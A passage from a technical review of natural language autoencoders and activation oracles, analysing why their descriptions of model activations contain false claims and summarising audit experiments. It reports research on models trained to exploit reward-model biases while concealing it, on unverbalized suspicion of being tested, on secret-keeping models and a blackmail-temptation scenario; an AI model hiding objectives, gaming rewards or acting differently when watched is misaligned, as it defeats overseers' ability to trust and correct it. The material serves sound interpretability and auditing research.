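| LatentQA | Answers to questions | Reference |
| Activation Oracles | Answers and nearby text | Reference |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | The source text, then answers | Reference |
| NLA, warm start | Claude's summaries | Reference |
| NLA, reinforcement learning | Text that lets the reconstructor recover the activation | Own |

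Decoders trained with these recipes can make false claims for at least four reasons, only one of which is exposure bias. The account below is inferred from how the methods work, not from measurements of real errors.

### Drift after an early mistake

Suppose an activation comes from a passage about Korean court records and clearly encodes Korea, but the verbalizer happens to begin with "Chinese imperial history". During the warm start, it only continued openings that Claude had written and that fit the activation, so it was never trained on an opening that conflicts with the activation. If it then mentions the Ming emperors and Beijing, those later claims are due to exposure bias, because the activation contained the information needed to avoid them.

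The activation stays in the prompt, so the verbalizer could use it to correct the text at any step. Late in a description, this depends on how much the verbalizer still uses the activation. Korakakis and Vlachos found that teacher-forced translation models relied less on the source sentence as the output grew. In an NLA, the source is typically a single vector, and the description can run to almost 500 tokens.

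Reinforcement learning should reduce this kind of error, because the verbalizer then trains on its own openings, and a description that returns to Korea will usually get a higher reward than one that continues about Beijing. The format may also help, because the verbalizer can start again with each new snippet. The question-answering verbalizers in the table never train on their own openings, but many of their answers are too short to drift far.

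### Details that the activation doesn't contain

Suppose the activation identifies the dynasty but leaves 20 of its kings equally likely. The source text names one of them, and so does the training description, because its author has read the text. Across many such examples, a verbalizer predicts best from the activation by giving each king a probability of 1/20.

A verbalizer that has learned this perfectly names the wrong king 95% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. It then gives that king's dates, wars and ministers, because the training descriptions always matched the details to the name. The verbalizer gives every token exactly the right probability given the activation and the tokens before it, so there is no exposure bias and its fit to the training descriptions cannot improve. If the description adds three details about the wrong king, a fact-checker will count four false claims,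 all from one guess.

The problem barely affects the training loss. Naming the king adds −log(1/20), or about 3 nats (the unit of a natural-logarithm loss). The later details add little more because, in training, the reference prefix already contains the right name. Averaged over a description of 100 tokens, the 3 nats add 0.03 per token.

Teacher forcing also penalizes hedging. A verbalizer that put half its probability on "one of the kings" and divided the rest among the 20 names would give the reference name a probability of 1/40. Its loss on that name would be 3.7 nats instead of 3.0, so training would push it back towards naming a king. The instructions given to Claude for the warm start allow hedging only where the language model would be uncertain about what comes next. They also invite specific examples from the text, and Claude has no reason to hedge about a name it has just read.

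Choosing the most probable name would help only if the activation made one name more likely than the others. If one king were six times as likely as each of the other 19, greedy decoding would be right 24% of the time and sampling about 9%.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner shows how little the teacher-forced loss depends on truth. They had Claude write warm-start descriptions that were related to the text but false. After training on these, the verbalizer's loss was 1.43, compared with 1.39 for ordinary descriptions, a result they couldn't explain. The difference of 0.04 is about as much as the king's name adds to the loss, but the comparison is loose because the two sets of descriptions differ in other ways, and even the false ones usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. The loss measures how well the verbalizer can predict a description from the activation, and a false description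 can be almost as predictable as a true one if its falsehoods follow a pattern. The reconstructor did much worse with the false descriptions at this stage, reaching an FVE of 0.33 instead of 0.61.

Lek and colleagues give an example of an error that seems to come from a detail missing from the activation. In the source, the performer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. In the NLA's description, it is Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Drift would more likely have led the verbalizer to repeat its first wrong name. The second and third surnames end much like "Grizzell", so the activation may have held traces of the spelling without the name itself.

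Swapping in a reference prefix, as researchers did with ordinary text, can't distinguish errors caused by drift from errors caused by missing information. If the reference prefix names the right king, a verbalizer gets the later details right in either case, because the prefix already contains the answer. A fair test would compare its continuation with the best one possible given both the activation and the existing prefix. By that standard, the verbalizer in the kings example makes no excess error, even though most of its descriptions are wrong.

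### Falling back on general knowledge

A verbalizer is a complete language model, so what it learned from ordinary text also affects its descriptions. Suppose an activation makes King A three times as likely as King B, but the verbalizer's original training text mentions King B ten times as often as King A. If the verbalizer combined these odds, it would name King B 77% of the time. Fine-tuning on descriptions that mention both kings equally often should correct this, but it may not if each king appears in them only a few times.

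This can happen at the first word, before the verbalizer has generated any text. It also produces a different pattern of errors than a missing detail does. When 20 kings are equally likely, two samples name the same king only 5% of the time. With Kings A and B, they agree about 65% of the time, usually on the wrong one, so a claim that recurs across samples isn't necessarily true.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* provides some evidence of how well a decoder can answer from general knowledge alone. When the researchers removed the adapter's output but kept the decoder's fine-tuned weights, the decoder still did far better than an untrained one on questions about sentiment or topic, because it had learned what answers to such questions tend to look like. It did much worse than the full system on specific facts and the gist of a text, so those answers do depend on the activation.

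A decoder that is asked a question can use this knowledge to infer an answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked a question-answering verbalizer about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it invented a rationale about making brand names memorable. They argue that an NLA is easier to interpret because its fixed prompt contains no hint about the subject, but acknowledge that its verbalizer could still infer things the activation doesn't encode.

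In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model whose training had included invented documents about the biases of reward models. The NLA's training texts contained none of these documents, yet its descriptions sometimes named the fictitious study behind them. The researchers interpret this as the NLA bringing out the model's hidden knowledge. But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so its weights also contained the knowledge, and a correct description doesn't show whether it came from the activation or the weights.

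### A reward for something other than truth

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a general introduction to the method, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but a false explanation can also do this. Suppose a decoder gives two descriptions of the activation from a passage about sixteenth-century Korean court records that names no king (the scores below are invented). "Korean history" is true but vague, and its reconstruction has a cosine of 0.80 with the activation, for a reward of −0.40. "A text about King Jungjong" is false, but the name suggests Korea, royalty and the right century. If it raises the cosine to 0.88, the reward is −0.24, and training makes the false description more likely.

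The reconstructor adapts to such habits because it trains on whatever the verbalizer writes. If the verbalizer often names a king when the activation indicates court records, the reconstructor learns to associate that name with court records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a private code in the wording. It isn't evidence against false names, because a false name stays false when the description is paraphrased or translated. The KL penalty doesn't remove false names either, because it keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-started version, including any tendency of that version to name a king when the activation doesn't identify one.

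A true statement, meanwhile, can earn nothing. Lek and colleagues show that if all vectors have length 1, the lowest average error that a reconstructor can achieve for a description *z* is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where μ(*z*) is the average of the activations that lead to that description. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Telling the reconstructor that it points east or west rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best achievable error is 2 with or without the information.

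Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction only tests whether a description picks out the right activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that he took this mostly as confirmation that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

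Training puts some pressure on descriptions to be true. The reconstructor starts out as a language model, so accurate words should generally lead it closer to the activation than inaccurate ones, and limited space favours useful claims over useless ones. This pressure is weakest for claims about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough to locate the activation. If the second claim were changed to say that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reward would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

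## Checks of activation descriptions against known facts

If an activation comes from a known passage, anyone can compare its description with that passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this systematically for the NLA they trained on Claude Opus 4.6, using ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims, judged whether the passage supported them, and sorted them by how specific they were. For example, a claim that the text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty concerns a theme, a claim that it mentions a man named Jungjong concerns an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail. Haiku made some mistakes, but the researchers considered it generally reliable.

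Vague claims were judged plausible much more often than precise ones. Zhang and Turner report rates of 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon court, which didn't appear in the passage.

Exposure bias could produce this pattern, because a detail usually depends on more of the verbalizer's own earlier words than a theme does. An activation that encodes the dynasty but not the source could also produce it. A model relying on general knowledge might also name the annals, since they are the best-known record of the period. Checking the first name in each description would be more informative, because a wrong name that follows only correct statements can't result from drift. But the audit grouped claims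 by specificity, not by position.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often a claim made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. Exposure bias and missing details would both produce this result, because neighbouring activations share much of their content, while an unlucky word or a random guess seldom recurs in a fresh sample. Counting repetitions wouldn't catch false claims that come from the verbalizer's general knowledge.

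The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so reconstruction is a poor test of whether any single claim is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that this ordering reflects closeness to the topic rather than truth. That seems right, since even an incorrect name for the king points to Korea. No prediction follows from exposure bias here, because the test only edits finished descriptions.

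### Claims with no text to check

The audit covers only claims about the passage. The passage contains nothing to check a claim that the model suspects a test or is planning a rhyme, and auditors want these claims most. They could be more accurate than the checkable claims, since a plan may be more prominent in an activation than a name from several hundred tokens earlier. But they could also be less accurate, because Claude wrote the warm-start descriptions from the text alone and the verbalizer therefore never trained on confirmed reports of thinking.

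The model's behaviour can serve as an indirect check. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option, then one question with the square next to a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. A judge then had to work out from the NLA's description alone whether the square had influenced the answer. The text doesn't state what the model would have done otherwise, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information of this kind. They cite later work by Karvonen and others in which several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

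Predictions in the descriptions can also be checked against what the model later writes. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai collected NLA descriptions of story-writing prompts before Qwen2.5-7B had written the stories. A language model extracted predictions from the descriptions and discarded any that merely restated the prompt. The finished stories matched 60.8% of the predictions. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because someone who knew only that a story was about a lighthouse keeper might correctly predict a storm. The failed predictions aren't specific evidence of exposure bias either, since the model may not yet have determined those parts of the story.

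### Answers that don't need the activation

A correct description may still reveal nothing about the target model beyond its input text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this for Patchscopes and for a decoder trained on LatentQA, but not for NLAs. The main experiments used either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B as both target and verbalizer.

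The first check used a benchmark from earlier papers, which asks, for example, for the currency of a country named in the text. The baseline was the same model given the text and the question but no activation. With Llama, the baseline answered 64% correctly, the LatentQA decoder 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. The LatentQA decoder beat the Llama baseline on the two kinds of question about athletes. But only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted, which favoured a decoder trained to answer briefly.

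Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This also averaged 64% when the model was given activations from every token. The result shows that verbalizers could score as well as they do by recovering the text and answering from their own knowledge, though it doesn't prove that they work this way. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, cite the same problem as one reason question-answering verbalizers are hard to evaluate.

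In the most direct test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on facts that the verbalizer had not been trained on. The fine-tuning data were biographies and interviews of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes suited the names. In a second, they were shuffled, and in a third, both names and attributes were made up. The table shows average accuracy over the six attributes with Llama.

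| Facts about the people | Target taught them | Verbalizer taught them | Question alone | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | Yes | No | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Attributes shuffled | Yes | No | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | Yes | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Made-up names and attributes | Yes | Yes | – | 35% | 24% |
| Made-up names and attributes | No | Yes | – | 37% | 27% |

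(Patchscopes produces one answer per layer of the verbalizer and gets credit if any of them is right, which inflates its scores.)

When the attributes suited the names, a verbalizer could guess many of them from the names alone. Shuffling the attributes removed most of that success. The verbalizer's answers then matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was reporting its own guesses. The last two rows are even more damaging, because once the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts, it scored at least as well on a target that had not learned them as on one that had.

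The row of zeros is weaker evidence than it looks, because a verbalizer would have to spell out an invented word that its training had never linked to any vector. The answer may also be hard to find in the activations. On a larger set of made-up people, with at most ten possible values per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38% of the time.

Exposure bias doesn't explain these failures. The answers are only a few words long, and a verbalizer that names the wrong country has usually made its mistake before it has generated much text. Reliance on general knowledge best explains the failures on shuffled attributes, and missing information probably contributes to the failures on made-up ones.

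### Faults of question-answering verbalizers

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their Opus verbalizer into an activation oracle, simple rewordings of a question shifted its scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In one test, they asked either why the assistant had given its answer or whether it had done so out of ethical concern, and the second wording contains a possible answer. The same test produced the invented rationale about memorable brand names, which was worded with complete confidence. The researchers think their training recipe, which used a single narrow dataset, worsened both the sensitivity to wording and the confident invention.

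Bai found an oracle that used its own prompt as evidence. When it was asked whether an interaction was an evaluation, its answer cited the structured format and the mention of a specific layer, which came from the placeholder text that held the activation, not from the interaction. Oracles trained on more tasks didn't do this.

The question's influence on the answer isn't exposure bias, because a researcher wrote the question, not the decoder. But the two problems may be related, because in both the decoder relies on nearby words when it should rely on the vector. Both could contribute to long inventions, with the question suggesting a topic and each invented detail making the next more likely.

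In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it. An oracle trained only on the original model's activations named the word 93% of the time while the copies were giving hints. Its accuracy stayed high when the copies wrote controlled text that revealed little about the word. So a verbalizer like this one can report something that only the fine-tuned model has learned, at least when the answer is a familiar word.

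Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles on activations from the secret-keeping copies, expecting the oracles to specialise. In the clearest condition, the original oracle recovered the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. With copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller. When a target had two secrets, an oracle trained on a copy with the secret "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and an oracle trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse.

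A linear classifier could still identify the secret from the oracle's late layers, so the information did reach the oracle. Removing the fine-tuning from some of its middle layers partly restored the answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every training activation and never helped answer a question. Exposure bias would not cause this failure, because the oracle gives the secret a low probability before it has written anything.

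Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an oracle for a confidence number gave no useful signal of whether its answer was correct. If the auditor could list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one worked best. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 samples was the best guide. Low agreement should expose random guesses and drift, but an oracle with a blind spot may give the same wrong answer 20 times.

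### Evidence that descriptions follow the activation

Some of the best evidence for NLAs comes from tests on vectors that no text produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* added and subtracted activations to form about 30,000 analogies such as king − man + woman, where the result should resemble "queen". The NLAs of four open models then described the results. When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80 to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected fourth word. They almost never contained the subtracted word, although it was closely related to one of the added words.

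In analogies where the activation for "woman" or its counterpart never led to the expected word on its own, the combined vector still did so 77 to 82% of the time. This suggests that the result was not just due to word association. Loose association probably wouldn't lead a verbalizer to avoid "man" either. However, the effect was weaker or absent at other positions in the prompt, and the test covers only single words, which are closer to themes than to details.

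Bazzani and Mossing found a case where a model did better with descriptions than with the text, the opposite of Li and colleagues' baseline result. Qwen3-8B had to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. It received either the document or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the document. It was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of 32 prompt wordings. The clues were in the text, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The NLA seems to have revealed information that Qwen3-8B had extracted from the text but couldn't report when asked.

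#### Editing a description to change behaviour

A stronger test is to change what a description says and see whether the model behaves accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between them, Δ, gave the direction in which to push the activation *h*:

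$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". Steering worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

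The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might only have made that word more likely in general. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. However, the effect is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but question whether it is a belief. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said even numbers were penalised.

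Neither experiment reveals much about exposure bias. The original description of the couplet contained invented lines of verse, but the edited version kept most of them, so their effects should largely cancel in Δ. Steering can therefore succeed even when much of a description is false.

### Suspicion of being tested

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a safety test, and their output doesn't always mention it. To measure this recognition in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grader judged that any description referred to an evaluation. The grader agreed with the researchers' judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions. Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the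 measure changed as expected.

The first check compared evaluations with ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. The second check added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it, and the rate of flagged transcripts moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations tried. The third check rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed level each time, although several of the differences were within noise.

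Random false claims can't easily explain these shifts. If one description in a thousand drifted into talk of a test, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts in every condition. Exposure bias could therefore cause false alarms without causing a difference between conditions. Šekrst and Geld raise the more serious alternative that the state represents a prompt's artificial style or benchmark format. Such a state would respond to the same changes without being a belief about a test.

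The measure also misses cases. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model openly mentioned a test more often than the NLA's descriptions did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark didn't mention the suspicion. Bai found that an NLA and an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B both flagged fewer than 5% of evaluation prompts, while asking the model directly gave a higher rate. But Qwen2.5-7B is much smaller than Opus 4.6, and a direct question may itself suggest to the model that it is being tested.

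Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created a test with a known answer for each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the methods they compared (linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens) reliably predicted the sign from earlier activations. The comparison didn't include NLAs. This test would be a better check of NLAs than the three manipulations, because it would show whether their descriptions are right about individual prompts.

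### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an automated auditor. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target model and use various tools. The target was the version of Haiku 3.5 mentioned earlier, which had been trained on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Its developers had then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases in those documents and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor succeeded if its report showed that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

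Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the target's training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a fixed set of learned features, brought no reliable improvement. Agents that could search all of the target's training data also succeeded more often with an NLA. The NLA did not help when agents could search only the pretraining data, because a simple search found the invented documents almost immediately. It also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases agents discovered.

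Some of this knowledge may have come from the verbalizer's own weights, but some evidence suggests that they aren't the full explanation. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and earlier research had also found no feature for reward-model bias at later layers. If the knowledge came only from the verbalizer's weights, the choice of layer should matter less.

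False details did little harm here because an agent could read many descriptions, look for a common theme and test it in conversation. The same approach worked on a problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. Those references led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

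### Picking out an activation without describing it

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested separately whether descriptions identify an activation and whether they are true of it, using an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the test picked the candidate whose vector was closest to the real activation. It picked the right description in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. That result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

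Small falsehoods barely increased the reconstruction error because they moved the reconstructed vector almost at right angles to the existing error. The vector was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation, and changing one word turned it by 1.6 degrees but increased the total error by only 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so a false description that kept the original wording gave a closer reconstruction than a true but reworded one.

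The 60.2% may be too low, because the experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. If the original claim was already false, both versions are wrong and the reconstructor has no reason to favor either. Suppose that half of the altered claims were originally false. A reconstructor that favored the true version 70% of the time when there was one, and picked at chance otherwise, would score 60% overall. Exposure bias plays no part in this comparison, since the verbalizer generates nothing during it. The reward better explains the result, because training never requires a description to rule out a similar but false one.

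Šekrst and Geld also argue, on philosophical grounds, that reconstruction cannot test an explanation the way an intervention can. They use an earlier experiment on Haiku 3.5 as an example. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and researchers found an internal feature for Texas that seemed to lead to the answer. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the researchers' explanation had been wrong, this test could have exposed it. In reconstruction, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, so a reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally, although only the first gives any information about how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

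The rhyme and reward experiments include an intervention of this kind for a few descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using other methods to confirm an NLA's descriptions. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works for ordinary behaviour but not for hidden motives. The only known answers about hidden motives are those researchers have planted in test models, and a production model has no such answers to check against.

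## Whether training on generated descriptions makes them more accurate

NLA training is a rough test of exposure bias because it starts with teacher forcing on Claude's descriptions and then switches to reinforcement learning on the verbalizer's own. If most of the verbalizer's false claims occurred because it had never been trained to continue its own text, they should become rarer in the second phase.

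The test is rough because the second phase, reinforcement learning, also changes the objective, so it could remove errors caused by drift and add as many of another kind. A constant rate of false claims therefore wouldn't rule out exposure bias, but it would show that training a verbalizer on its own text isn't enough to make it accurate.

### Reconstruction as the reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

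Smaller open models did worse. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge its claims about 1,000 texts the NLA hadn't trained on. The share of plausible claims, meaning those true of the text, fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training, so false claims rose from 79 to about 92 in every 100. If drift had caused 50 of the original 79 and reinforcement learning had removed them all, errors with other causes would have had to grow from 29 to about 92. That could happen, but it is more likely that drift never caused most of the errors.

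Lek and colleagues repeated the standard recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model compared each claim with the source text and labelled it supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, which can't be checked against the source. By the end of training, 78 to 84% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, up to 11 percentage points more than at the warm start. In four NLAs that Anthropic released, the share was 76 to 93%.

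Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index". These are less informative than they look, partly because the index mostly reflects writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and repetition. It averages the relative growth of these defects with that of bad claims, and the defects roughly doubled or more while bad claims grew by less than a fifth. Also, any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, whether or not one affects the other.

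The descriptions did become more informative about their sources by some measures, but the gain for a reader was modest. Lek and colleagues had a judge answer questions about a source from its own description, and again from the description of a similar source with a different answer. The log probability of the right answer was 0.6 to 1.1 nats higher with the matching description after the warm start, and 1.2 to 2.4 nats higher within a few hundred updates. Most of this growth came from the mismatched descriptions misleading the judge more. Compared with no description, the matching one raised the log probability by 0.19 to 0.29 nats at first and by 0.31 to 0.49 nats later.

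#### Training on false descriptions

Zhang and Turner also changed the descriptions used in the warm start. In one version, each ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it every time, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, and words that are the same for every activation don't help the reconstructor, so training replaces them with more useful ones.

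False claims persisted through reinforcement learning much better. The third version used the related but false descriptions, whose teacher-forced loss was nearly as low as that of ordinary ones. Its FVE after reinforcement learning was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its final claims were implausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites the same contrast, 0.7% plausible claims against 7.6%, at nearly equal FVE.

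Hundreds of iterations of reinforcement learning on the verbalizer's own text raised the share of plausible claims in this version only from 0.08% to 0.7%, and the verbalizer still made almost no true claims. The KL penalty may be part of the reason, since it keeps the verbalizer close to its warm start. The reward also favored true descriptions only slightly, because false ones led to nearly as good a reconstruction.

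Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for that. First, even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the description's final paragraph, which covers that word, matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained on only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. If the verbalizer always wrote "Portuguese fishing" for Latin American textiles, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for. The experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

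### Rewards based on the source text

During training, developers have the text that each activation came from, so they can reward descriptions for agreeing with it. Zhao and colleagues do this in a method called AVPO (activation verbalization through preference optimization). A decoder first learns by teacher forcing to reproduce a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. It then writes eight attempts for each activation, and DPO trains it to prefer the attempt with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. The reward is

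$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

*G* and *D* measure how well a separate model can answer one question about the gist of the source and one about a detail, using only the attempt. *A* measures the overlap in proper nouns and numbers:

$$A = \frac{2 \times \text{number shared}}{\text{number in source} + \text{number in attempt}}$$

If the source contains "Joseon", "Jungjong" and "1519" and the attempt contains "Joseon" and "Sejong", *A* is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2), or 0.4. Wrong and missing names both lower the score.

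The main results are for a 4-billion-parameter decoder that reads activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The overall score averages the gist and detail scores.

| | Teacher forcing | One round of DPO | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Highly repetitive outputs | 1.5% | 10.8% | 36.6% |
| Average length in words | 29 | 41 | 48 |

The best question-answering verbalizer scored 0.492, a large improvement, but the score measures how many answers a reader can recover, not how many of the claims are false. A longer text has more chances to include the answer, but it can also include more errors.

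Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder on the preferred attempts alone to see whether it just needed better examples. They ran this control with one round of training, on a decoder that reads activations from a model of its own type, so the scores differ from those above.

| Training | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing on source texts | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
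| Then fine-tuning on preferred attempts | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 |
| Then DPO instead | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

The decoder generated the preferred attempts, so fine-tuning on them trains it to continue its own prefixes, but this barely improved the gist and detail scores. It is only a partial test of exposure bias, because the best of eight attempts contains fewer mistakes than usual and so provides little training in recovering from them. DPO also uses the worst attempt as an example of what to avoid. The pattern was different for names and numbers, which became slightly more accurate after fine-tuning on preferred attempts and slightly less accurate after DPO, so the gain in recoverable answers didn't come from more accurate names.

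Zhao and colleagues then tested an AVPO decoder, built on Llama-3.1-8B, using 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, which are unlike its training texts. They counted an age as right if it was within two years of the correct age.

| Method | Invented a name | Right name | Right age | Right sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering verbalizers | 87–99% | 1–9% | 32–39% | 99–100% |
| AVPO, teacher forcing only | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
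| AVPO, four rounds of DPO | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| Guessing without a description | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

DPO removed most of the decoder's advantage over guessing for age and all of it for sex. Zhao and colleagues note that the rewards seldom concerned such attributes.

AVPO rarely invented names, but it almost never got the name right either. Training on its own text can't explain the low rate of invention, because the teacher-forced version invented the fewest names. The most likely reason is that a decoder reproducing a sentence can write "a 45-year-old woman" and leave the name out, whereas a verbalizer asked for the patient's name will usually give one.

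#### Rewarding true claims directly

Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had already trained on their own text for 500 iterations and added a reward for accuracy during 50 more. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and four possible continuations, then gave each description a score *s* from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its claims. The training added

$$0.0213 \times \frac{s-5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward, with the constant chosen so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. They report a substantial improvement in the accuracy of claims about the source, with no meaningful loss on their other tests except a lower sensitivity to concepts that they had injected into the activations.

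Because these verbalizers trained on their own text both before and after the change, the new reward is the most likely cause of the improvement. However, the improvement is measured against the starting checkpoint, not against a model given 50 more iterations of ordinary training. Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the final claims, so some of the gain may reflect that model's grading biases.

When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, one source text announces a Korean language event and mentions Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting". Bazzani and Mossing treat this vagueness as a failure, so they kept the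 accuracy phase short. But the vague description is a failure only if the activation identifies the university, and is otherwise the better of the two.
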